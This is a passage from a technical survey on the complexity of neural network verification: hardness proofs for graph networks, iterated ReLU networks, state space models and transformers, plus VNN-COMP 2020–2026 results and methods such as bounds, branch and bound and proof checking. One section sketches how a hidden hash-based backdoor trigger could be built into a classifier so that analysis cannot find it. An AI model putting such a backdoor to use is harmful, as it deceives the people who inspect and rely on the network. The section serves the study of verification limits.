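The conditions in Sälzer and colleagues' preprint contain two slips. They have one □ too many, which fixes each variable one level too late. They also prevent a true variable from becoming false at the next level, but allow a false variable to become true at one of the two neighbours. If only the first slip were corrected, the false formula ∃y∀x (x ≠ y) would be accepted as true, because the ∃ player could choose y = false and y could then become true at the neighbour where x is false. The conditions listed above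 avoid both slips.

The last step turns the modal formula into a graph network with one feature for each part of the formula. The network's activation function is truncated ReLU, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

| Part of the formula | What truncated ReLU receives |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | 1 − φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ + ψ − 1 |
| ◇φ | the sum of φ over the neighbours |

The reduction needs no separate rule for □, because □φ means ¬◇¬φ. Each node has at most two neighbours, so no sum exceeds 2 and three bits are enough. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some node in some graph gets a positive output. Such a node is a counterexample to "the output is at most 0". The reduction therefore swaps yes and no answers, but the problem is still PSPACE-hard, because a program with polynomial memory can reverse its answer.

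The proof covers only features that are 0 or 1. In a number format with fractions, a feature could also be ½, which could make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfiable, as in the faulty 2017 proof for ReLU networks. In fixed-point arithmetic, a few extra layers can fix this by repeatedly doubling each feature and capping it at 1, which turns every positive value into 1.

Here the graph contains the ∃ player's strategy, with a separate node for each position in the game. The reduction to quantised feedforward networks instead encoded the strategy in very long numbers.

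### A sum over the whole graph

Many graph networks also have a global readout, which gives every node in each layer the sum of the features of all nodes in the graph. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, study three questions about such networks:

- Does the network accept every node that meets a given condition? For example, does it classify every power plant that serves over a thousand users as essential?
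- Does every node that the network accepts meet the condition?
- Does some accepted node meet the condition?

The third question is NEXPTIME-complete. The other two are coNEXPTIME-complete, so their "no" answers have the exponentially long certificates. Because NP and NEXPTIME are provably different, none of the three questions has a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = PSPACE.

A readout adds only one sum per layer to the work of running a network, but it makes verification harder because the depth-first search no longer works. Without a readout, the search can safely treat a node it reaches along two paths as two separate nodes, because copying a node leaves every sum over neighbours unchanged. With a readout, the copy changes the sum over the whole graph. A readout can also enforce a condition at every node, however far away. Suppose each node has n features that form a binary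 counter, and every node below the maximum must have a neighbour whose counter is one higher. Starting from 0, this forces a path of 2ⁿ nodes, which is too long for a search that stores a whole branch.

The hardness proof uses a tiling problem instead of TQBF. A Wang tile is a square with a colour on each side. Given some tile types, a number n in unary and the bottom row, the problem is to decide whether one can complete a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid so that touching sides have the same colour. The grid is a torus, so its right edge joins its left and its top joins its bottom. In the graph, each grid square is a node, and extra nodes show which way is east and which is north.

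Going east and then north must lead to the same square as going north and then east. Message passing alone can't check this, because every sum over neighbours is the same whether the two routes end at one shared node or at two identical copies of it. With a readout, the network can count the square nodes and reject any graph with more than 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ of them. This limit allows only one node per position, so both routes end at the same node.

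A program that checks a tiling row by row has to store a whole row to compare it with the next. For n = 20, a row has 1,048,576 tiles. As far as anyone knows, polynomial memory is not enough for this problem.

To show that exponential time is enough, Chernobrovkin and colleagues sort nodes into types. A type assigns a value to every expression in the formula, and these values must be consistent at a single node. There are exponentially many types, and nodes of the same type can share the same neighbours. The algorithm therefore only has to guess how many nodes of each type the graph has and how many neighbours of each type a node of a given type has, then check the sums. One step replaces repeated addition with multiplication, which they note is valid for some fixed-point formats but not for floating point. In 64-bit floating point, for example, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than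 1, but 10 × 0.1 gives exactly 1.

The reduction needs numbers of at least 2n bits to count the squares, so it doesn't show that networks using numbers of a fixed width, such as eight bits, are equally hard to verify. The problem is also NEXPTIME-complete for truncated-ReLU networks that compute with whole numbers of any size, so rounding is not the cause of the hardness.

If the instance includes a limit, written in unary, on the number of nodes in the graph, the third question is NP-complete and the others are coNP-complete. Even with this limit, verification can be slow. In tests with a prototype, going from one node to two dramatically increased the verification time.

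### One small network, applied again and again

In recurrent threshold networks each neuron stores one bit, which keeps reachability in PSPACE. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks that compute with exact fractions and run repeatedly on their own output. The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, and no layer has more than four neurons. They prove that such networks are Turing-complete. Given any Turing machine, one can construct in polynomial time a network that simulates it step by step. The number of layers grows with the machine.

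Two of the numbers store the tape to the left and right of the head. The encoding uses base 4, with digit 1 for a 0 and digit 3 for a 1. For example, 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. To read the first symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and gets 3.4375, which lies between 3 and 4, so the symbol is 1. Subtracting 3 leaves 0.4375, the code for 01. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between numbers with different first digits, so a continuous function such as a ReLU network can tell them apart. Ordinary binary would leave no gap, since 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number but would represent different tapes.

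Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, however, and verification problems cover whole boxes of inputs. A ReLU network can't convert every point of a box into a valid code, because any continuous function from a box to the valid codes is constant. Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth number to detect invalid codes. It starts at 0, becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit, and never returns to 0. For example, 0.6 multiplied by 4 is 2.4, which falls in the gap between 2 and 3, so the fourth number becomes positive. The output condition requires the fourth number to be 0.

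The reachability problem asks whether some starting point in a given region leads to a state in another region within T steps. Its complexity depends on how the instance gives T:

- If T is in unary, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is in binary, it is NEXPTIME-complete. The run can be exponentially long, and so can the string encoded in the starting point, which a program has to guess.
- If there is no limit, it is undecidable, because an algorithm for it could tell whether any Turing machine halts.

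Estimating the smallest possible output to within less than ¼ is hard for the same classes. For a single pass through a network, verification is NP-complete at width 4 and takes polynomial time at width 1. The case of width 2 is open.

None of the three reachability problems is known to be PSPACE-complete. The relevant tape grows with the number of steps, so a time limit also limits memory, and without a time limit memory is unbounded too. PSPACE becomes relevant if precision is limited. If every number has b bits, with b given in unary, a program can guess a starting point and simulate the run in polynomial memory.

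The simulation also needs exact arithmetic, because each shift of the tape multiplies errors by 4. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for only about 26 tape cells. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem with a time limit to be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states, but have not proved it.

### State space models and transformers

A state space model is an alternative to the transformer for processing text, and it reads a string one symbol at a time. At each symbol, every layer multiplies its stored vector h by a matrix and adds a vector that depends on the symbol. A small ReLU network then computes the layer's output. In a time-invariant model, the matrix is the same at every step. In a diagonal model, the matrix may depend on the symbol, but each entry of h affects only itself.

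*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) covers the problem of deciding whether a given state space model accepts any string. The problem is PSPACE-complete for diagonal models whose bit-width is either a constant of at least six or given in unary. It is in PSPACE because a program can guess the string symbol by symbol and store only the current vectors. If the same vectors occur twice, the part of the string between them can be removed without affecting acceptance, so the program only needs to consider strings of at most exponential length.

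The hardness proof is a reduction from satisfiability for linear temporal logic on finite strings, which is PSPACE-complete. Formulas in this logic describe strings using operators such as "φ holds at the next position" and "φ holds until ψ does". A short formula can require a very long string, for instance by using n true/false variables as a counter that increases by one at every position.

The model reads the string backwards, so "next" refers to the symbol it has just read. It remembers that symbol by dividing the old value by 4 and adding the new one, which keeps the digits apart as in the tape encoding. For "until", an entry u of the vector follows the rule

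new u = φ · (old u) + ψ

where φ and ψ are 0 or 1. The factor φ changes with the input, which a time-invariant model does not allow. For time-invariant models with a unary bit-width, the problem is only known to be NP-hard and in PSPACE.

As printed, this rule is flawed because it lets u grow too large. If φ and ψ are both true at 100 positions in a row, u reaches 100, which does not fit into six bits. The proof limits the layer's output to 1, but not u. The overflow is harmless if numbers stop at the largest value, but if they wrap around, u can return to 0 when it should be positive. Multiplying by φ ∧ ¬ψ instead of φ keeps u at 0 or 1 and repairs the proof.

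With exact numbers, the problem is undecidable for both kinds of model. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem for two-counter machines, which is undecidable. The string lists the steps of a run, and the model adds up the changes to each counter and checks every step. A counter can't exceed the length of the string, so the problem remains undecidable even if the precision grows only logarithmically with that length. If the instance includes a limit on the string's length, written in unary, the problem is NP-complete, with hardness shown by a reduction from 0–1 integer programming.

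For transformer encoders, *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that the same question is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard with fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary position encodings. A reduction from TQBF could not prove this unless PSPACE = NEXPTIME. The difference from state space models is probably due to attention, which can compare any two positions, whereas a state space model summarises the input so far in a vector of fixed size.

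| Model | Question | Assumptions | Class | Source problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised graph network | Does every node in every graph meet the specification? | Bit-width in unary | PSPACE-complete | TQBF, through modal logic |
| The same | The same | Also a fixed number of layers and a unary limit on neighbours | In coNP | None |
| Quantised graph network with readout | Does some accepted node meet a condition? | Bit-width in unary, no wrap-around | NEXPTIME-complete | Tiling |
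| The same | The same | Also a unary limit on the number of nodes | NP-complete | SAT |
| Iterated ReLU network of width 4 | Can it reach a region within T steps? | Exact fractions, T in unary | NP-complete | Machine simulation |
| The same | The same | Exact fractions, T in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Machine simulation |
| The same | Can it ever reach the region? | Exact fractions | Undecidable | Machine simulation |
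| Diagonal state space model | Does it accept some string? | Bit-width constant (at least six) or in unary | PSPACE-complete | Linear temporal logic |
| Diagonal or time-invariant state space model | The same | Exact or logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Simulation of two-counter machines |
| The same | Does it accept some string of length at most n? | n in unary | NP-complete | 0–1 integer programming |
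| Transformer encoder | Does it accept some input? | Fixed-width arithmetic, arbitrary position encodings | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | A NEXPTIME-hard problem |

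## What the hardness results say about trained networks

If a question about networks is PSPACE-hard, no program can answer it correctly for every network in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. The theorems don't rule out analysing trained networks.

### What the theorems rule out

If P ≠ PSPACE, then for every correct and fast method there are networks that it fails to settle. These networks may differ from method to method, and no single network is left unsettled by all of them. The answer for any one network is either yes or no, so a program can compare its input with that network, print the stored answer if they match, and print "don't know" otherwise. This program exists even if nobody knows which answer to store. The hardness results therefore apply to the problem over all networks, not to any single network, just as the hardness of TQBF does not apply to any single formula.

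The theorems also do not establish how large a network has to be before analysis becomes slow. PSPACE-hardness, like NP-hardness, does not rule out methods whose running time falls between polynomial and exponential. A method that takes 2 to the power n^0.01 steps would need fewer than three steps for n = 1,000,000, while one that takes n⁵⁰ steps, which counts as fast because its running time is polynomial, would need 10³⁰⁰. Few theorists expect TQBF to have a method of the first kind.

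### Weights set by hand

All the reductions use networks with weights chosen for the proof. Training instead starts from weights that are usually random and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. It might never produce the networks that the proofs rely on.

A theorem about trained networks would have to specify the architecture, the examples, the starting weights and the training method, because otherwise it would be too easy to prove. For example, we can build a ReLU network from a formula, run it on any set of inputs, and use its outputs as the training labels. If training starts from the network's own weights, the error is already zero and nothing changes, so technically every hand-built ReLU network is also a trained one. People want to know about networks that start from random weights and learn from ordinary data. The reductions don't show whether such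 networks encode formulas.

Developers of verifiers test their tools on both trained networks and networks built from formulas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark called SAT ReLU in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It has 100 networks built from random 3-CNF formulas, half of them satisfiable. The right answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers. The largest formulas have 100 variables and at most 500 clauses. The networks are the same size as in Sälzer and Lange's construction, so they have at most 700 hidden units. SAT solvers decide random formulas of that size easily, so a network that encodes a formula isn't necessarily hard to analyse.

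A trained network can also become harder to analyse without changing what it computes. Another benchmark in the competition uses a tool called Relusplitter, which takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. It works on stable units, which are always active or always inactive for the inputs in question. Suppose a unit receives a sum z that always lies between 2 and 6. The unit is always active and outputs z. Since

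z = ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z) + 4

one could replace it with two units, each of which is active for some inputs and inactive for others. The output is the same, but a verifier now has more cases to consider. The difficulty of analysing a network therefore depends partly on how its weights represent the function, so even a simple function doesn't guarantee an easy analysis.

### Hard on average, but for which networks?

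For some problems in PSPACE, random instances are provably almost as hard as the worst ones. The argument, like the proof that IP = PSPACE, uses polynomials. Suppose quantified formulas are written as strings of M bits. Then there is exactly one polynomial p in M variables that has no variable raised to a power above 1 and that equals 1 at the string of every true formula and 0 at every other string of M bits. A program can compute the value of p at any point, modulo a prime larger than M + 1, in polynomial memory by adding up 2ᴹ terms one at a time.

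We can decide whether the formula with string c is true by choosing a random list of numbers r and computing p at the points c + r, c + 2r, and so on up to c + (M + 1)r. These points lie on a line through c. Along this line, p is a polynomial of degree at most M in one variable, so its values at the M + 1 points are enough to compute its value at c. Each point, taken alone, is completely random, so a fast method that computes p correctly at nearly all points would decide every formula with high probability. For M = 1,000, "nearly all" means all but one in 3,003.

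For example, the two-bit function "a ≠ b" has the polynomial a + b − 2ab. Its value at (1, 0) modulo 101 can be found using the line from (1, 0) with step r = (5, 9). At the next three points on the line, (6, 9), (11, 18) and (16, 27), the polynomial has the values 8, 37 and 88. Because the polynomial has degree 2, its value at (1, 0) is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 24 − 111 + 88 = 1, which is correct because 1 ≠ 0.

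Computing p one bit at a time gives yes/no questions in PSPACE, which the reductions turn into questions about networks. The resulting networks are hard to analyse in this average sense, unless TQBF has a fast randomised algorithm. But they are still built by hand, with random numbers in place of the formula. Average-case hardness depends on how instances are distributed, and there is no reason to think that training produces networks with this distribution.

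Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, many of their circuit-discovery problems have no polynomial-time method that is correct in "all but a small number of cases", meaning all but at most polynomially many instances of each length. This does not rule out methods that succeed on most instances. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. A method that failed on 2⁵⁰⁰ of them would make far too many errors for the theorem to rule it out, yet it would practically never fail on a randomly chosen string. They also rule out randomised methods that are correct, or fast, with high probability. In those results the probability is over the method's random choices, and the network can still be the worst possible one.

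### Why a rare hard case can matter

A guarantee for every network must cover unusual ones, including those that somebody has deliberately made that way. For example, ReLU gadgets can compute a hash function, because gadgets for "and" and "not" are enough to build any Boolean circuit. A hash function turns an input into a short string, and a secure one makes it practically impossible to find an input that produces a given string. Someone could add neurons to a trained classifier that hash some of the pixels, compare the result with a stored 256-bit string, and change the classification if they match. The person who chose the string knows a picture that triggers the change, but anyone else would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ pictures. An inspector might notice the extra neurons and remove them, but could not find the trigger by analysing what the network does.

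The part of a network that makes it hard to analyse can be small. Sharma and Srivastava's construction for 101 variables uses about 38,000 neurons, which would be less than 4% of a recurrent network with a million. The rest could come from ordinary training, and deciding whether the output neuron ever fires would be no easier than for the construction alone.

The competition's benchmark for problems of this kind, SoundnessBench, contains properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search method, projected gradient descent, has difficulty finding. This method starts from an input and repeatedly changes it to bring the network's output closer to violating the property. If the search misses the counterexample, an unsound verifier may wrongly report that the network is safe.

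Researchers disagree about what stops verification and interpretability from working on larger networks. Adolfi and colleagues regard the problems' inherent difficulty as a fundamental cause. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point to graphics memory, because the standard methods need all the weights, and other tables of similar size, on one processor. In one of their tests, a network with a single hidden layer took 26.8 gigabytes, and splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each needed. Both explanations can be right, for different networks. If a method runs out of memory before making its first case distinction, the failure is not due to the difficulty that the theorems describe.

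The argument against relying on worst-case theorems is that real networks have structure that analysis methods can exploit. Even *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, which contains the PSPACE-hardness theorem, notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and that advanced tools nevertheless "scale beyond toy networks", though how far they scale has to be determined by experiment.

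### What verifiers could do in 2020

The same paper reports experiments on a classifier with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit arithmetic, trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. For each test image, the solver had to determine whether the classification could change if each pixel's value changed by at most a given number of steps, called the attack radius. At radius 1, this covers up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits.

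| Attack radius | Settled by the best earlier set-up | Settled by the improved solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the improved solver settled 87.4% of cases at radius 1 and 40.9% at radius 4.

Most of the improvement came from a simple step before the search, in which the solver computes a range for the sum that each neuron receives. If a sum always lies between −40 and −3, for example, the neuron always outputs 0 and the solver can drop it from the search. The solver settled 318 of the MNIST cases with all the improvements and 88 without this one, although the problem's complexity class was the same in both runs.

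### What verifiers can do in 2026

The 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 3,373 cases in its regular track, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier had to prove the property or find an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN won, settling 94% of the cases. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

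| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. SuperSimple is deliberately basic. It searches for a violation by gradient descent, then makes one attempt at a proof without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. The gap fits the theory, since a single bad input shows a violation, while a proof has to cover every input. The comparison is rough, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks.

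The 94% figure is not an estimate for networks in general, because the participants proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include in the regular track. Some proposers had removed the cases that a basic method could prove, and others had removed those where a search found a violation. The time limits were also short, about two minutes per case for one well-known set of aircraft controllers.

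Network sizes can also be misleading. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, over 2,600 times as many as the 2020 classifier. But the competition included only 18 cases for it, and in some of them only one pixel could change. The two image transformers had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers each, because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. Current language models, which are also transformers, have billions of parameters.

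The clearest evidence about trained networks comes from another benchmark, by Konstantin Kaulen, who also wrote SuperSimple. He took six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%) undecided. For one network, the share was 14.3%. That network classifies 85.4% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved that 60.3% of all the images stay correctly classified under small changes. Because of the undecided cases, the true share could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

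Only 1.3% of cases remained undecided for the two networks trained to withstand changes four times as large, so a larger radius did not mean more undecided cases. But those networks classified fewer than 58% of the images correctly. Training can make a network much easier to verify, at least partly by making it less accurate.

Verification is much less advanced when it must reproduce the software's arithmetic exactly. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of them and a wrong one for 3%. One function in the study, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows when computed without rounding, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops slightly below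 0.9375 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

These low scores are not evidence for PSPACE-hardness, because the networks are quantised at a fixed width of 32 bits, which puts verification in NP. Manino and colleagues also report that most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out. The tools had apparently scored poorly in part because few developers had worked on code of this kind.

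### Giving up completeness

The most common way round the hardness is to allow the answer "don't know". A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and incomplete if it sometimes gives no answer. Take the network

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y between −1 and 1

and try to prove that its output is always below 2.5. The true maximum is 2.

Interval propagation computes a range for each unit separately. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and the total is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because x + y and x − y cannot both be 2.

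Linear relaxation keeps each bound as a function of the inputs. If z lies between −2 and 2, then ReLU(z) is at most (z + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives x + 2, which is at most 3. This is better, but still too weak to prove the property. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes this as a barrier for any method that relaxes each neuron separately. Bounding several neurons together can overcome it. In the example, the sum of the two ReLUs is at most x + 1, so the output is at most 2 and the property holds. Such bounds take a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few promising neurons. On networks trained on MNIST, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more cases than the original.

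A complete method can start from the weak bound of 3 and distinguish cases, a procedure called branch and bound:

- If x + y ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 2.
- If x + y ≥ 0 and x − y ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 2.
- If both sums are at least 0, the output is 2x, which is at most 2.

Three cases are enough here, but k such units can produce 2ᵏ cases, which makes the problem hard again in the worst case. Good bounds reduce the number by settling many cases early. α,β-CROWN combines optimised linear bounds with branching and processes thousands of cases in parallel.

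An incomplete method fails to reach an answer more often as its bounds get looser. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a deeper network's calculations between two processors, they had to use intervals for some of the layers. With three such groups of layers, the bounds differed from those on a single processor by more than 700. The bounds were still sound, but such loose bounds rarely prove anything useful.

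Some tools give up soundness instead. The competition entry SobolBox samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developers call these results "high-confidence but unsound". Another tool, NNV, can switch to a statistical method for large networks, whose guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Neither tool helps against a hidden trigger like the one with the hash function, because a random sample will almost never contain it.

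### Asking for less

One can also keep a complete method and ask a narrower question. Most of the classifier benchmarks concern small changes to one given image. A proof for 10,000 test images doesn't cover the next image a camera takes. The competition's benchmark for safety certificates in control systems covers every possible state, but its networks have only two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

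Limiting the number of steps makes questions about recurrent networks easier, but the answer applies only to those steps. Fixing the bit-width also makes questions about quantised networks easier, but the problem is still NP-complete, and the result is valid only for that width and rounding method.

Questions with alternating quantifiers don't always require a complete strategy table. Some solvers for quantified formulas work with counterexamples. Take

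∃y ∀x₁ … ∀x₅₀ (y ∨ x₁)

The solver first tries y = 0. It then looks for values of the other variables that make the matrix false and finds x₁ = 0. It now considers only values of y that also work for this counterexample, so it tries y = 1. This has no counterexample, so the formula is true. Two rounds were enough, although the ∀ variables have 2⁵⁰ settings. In the worst case, such a solver may need exponentially many rounds.

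The same procedure can search for a short sufficient reason for a network's decision. One program picks a set of features, and a verifier searches for an input that matches the original on those features but gets a different decision. Each such input rules out every set of features on which it matches the original, so the next set must include a feature where the two differ. A fast verifier shortens each round, but the number of rounds can still be exponential.

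### Checking the verifier

All these guarantees assume that the verifier works correctly. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. A reported violation is easy to check by running the network on the reported input. For the answer that no violation exists, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) has the verifier record its case distinctions and, for each case, a short calculation showing that no violation is possible. A much simpler program can then check this record.

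The records can be enormous, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues shorten them by removing intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use. On average, their best method made the records 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Shorter records make it practical to check more of the proofs that verifiers find, although the worst case stays the same.
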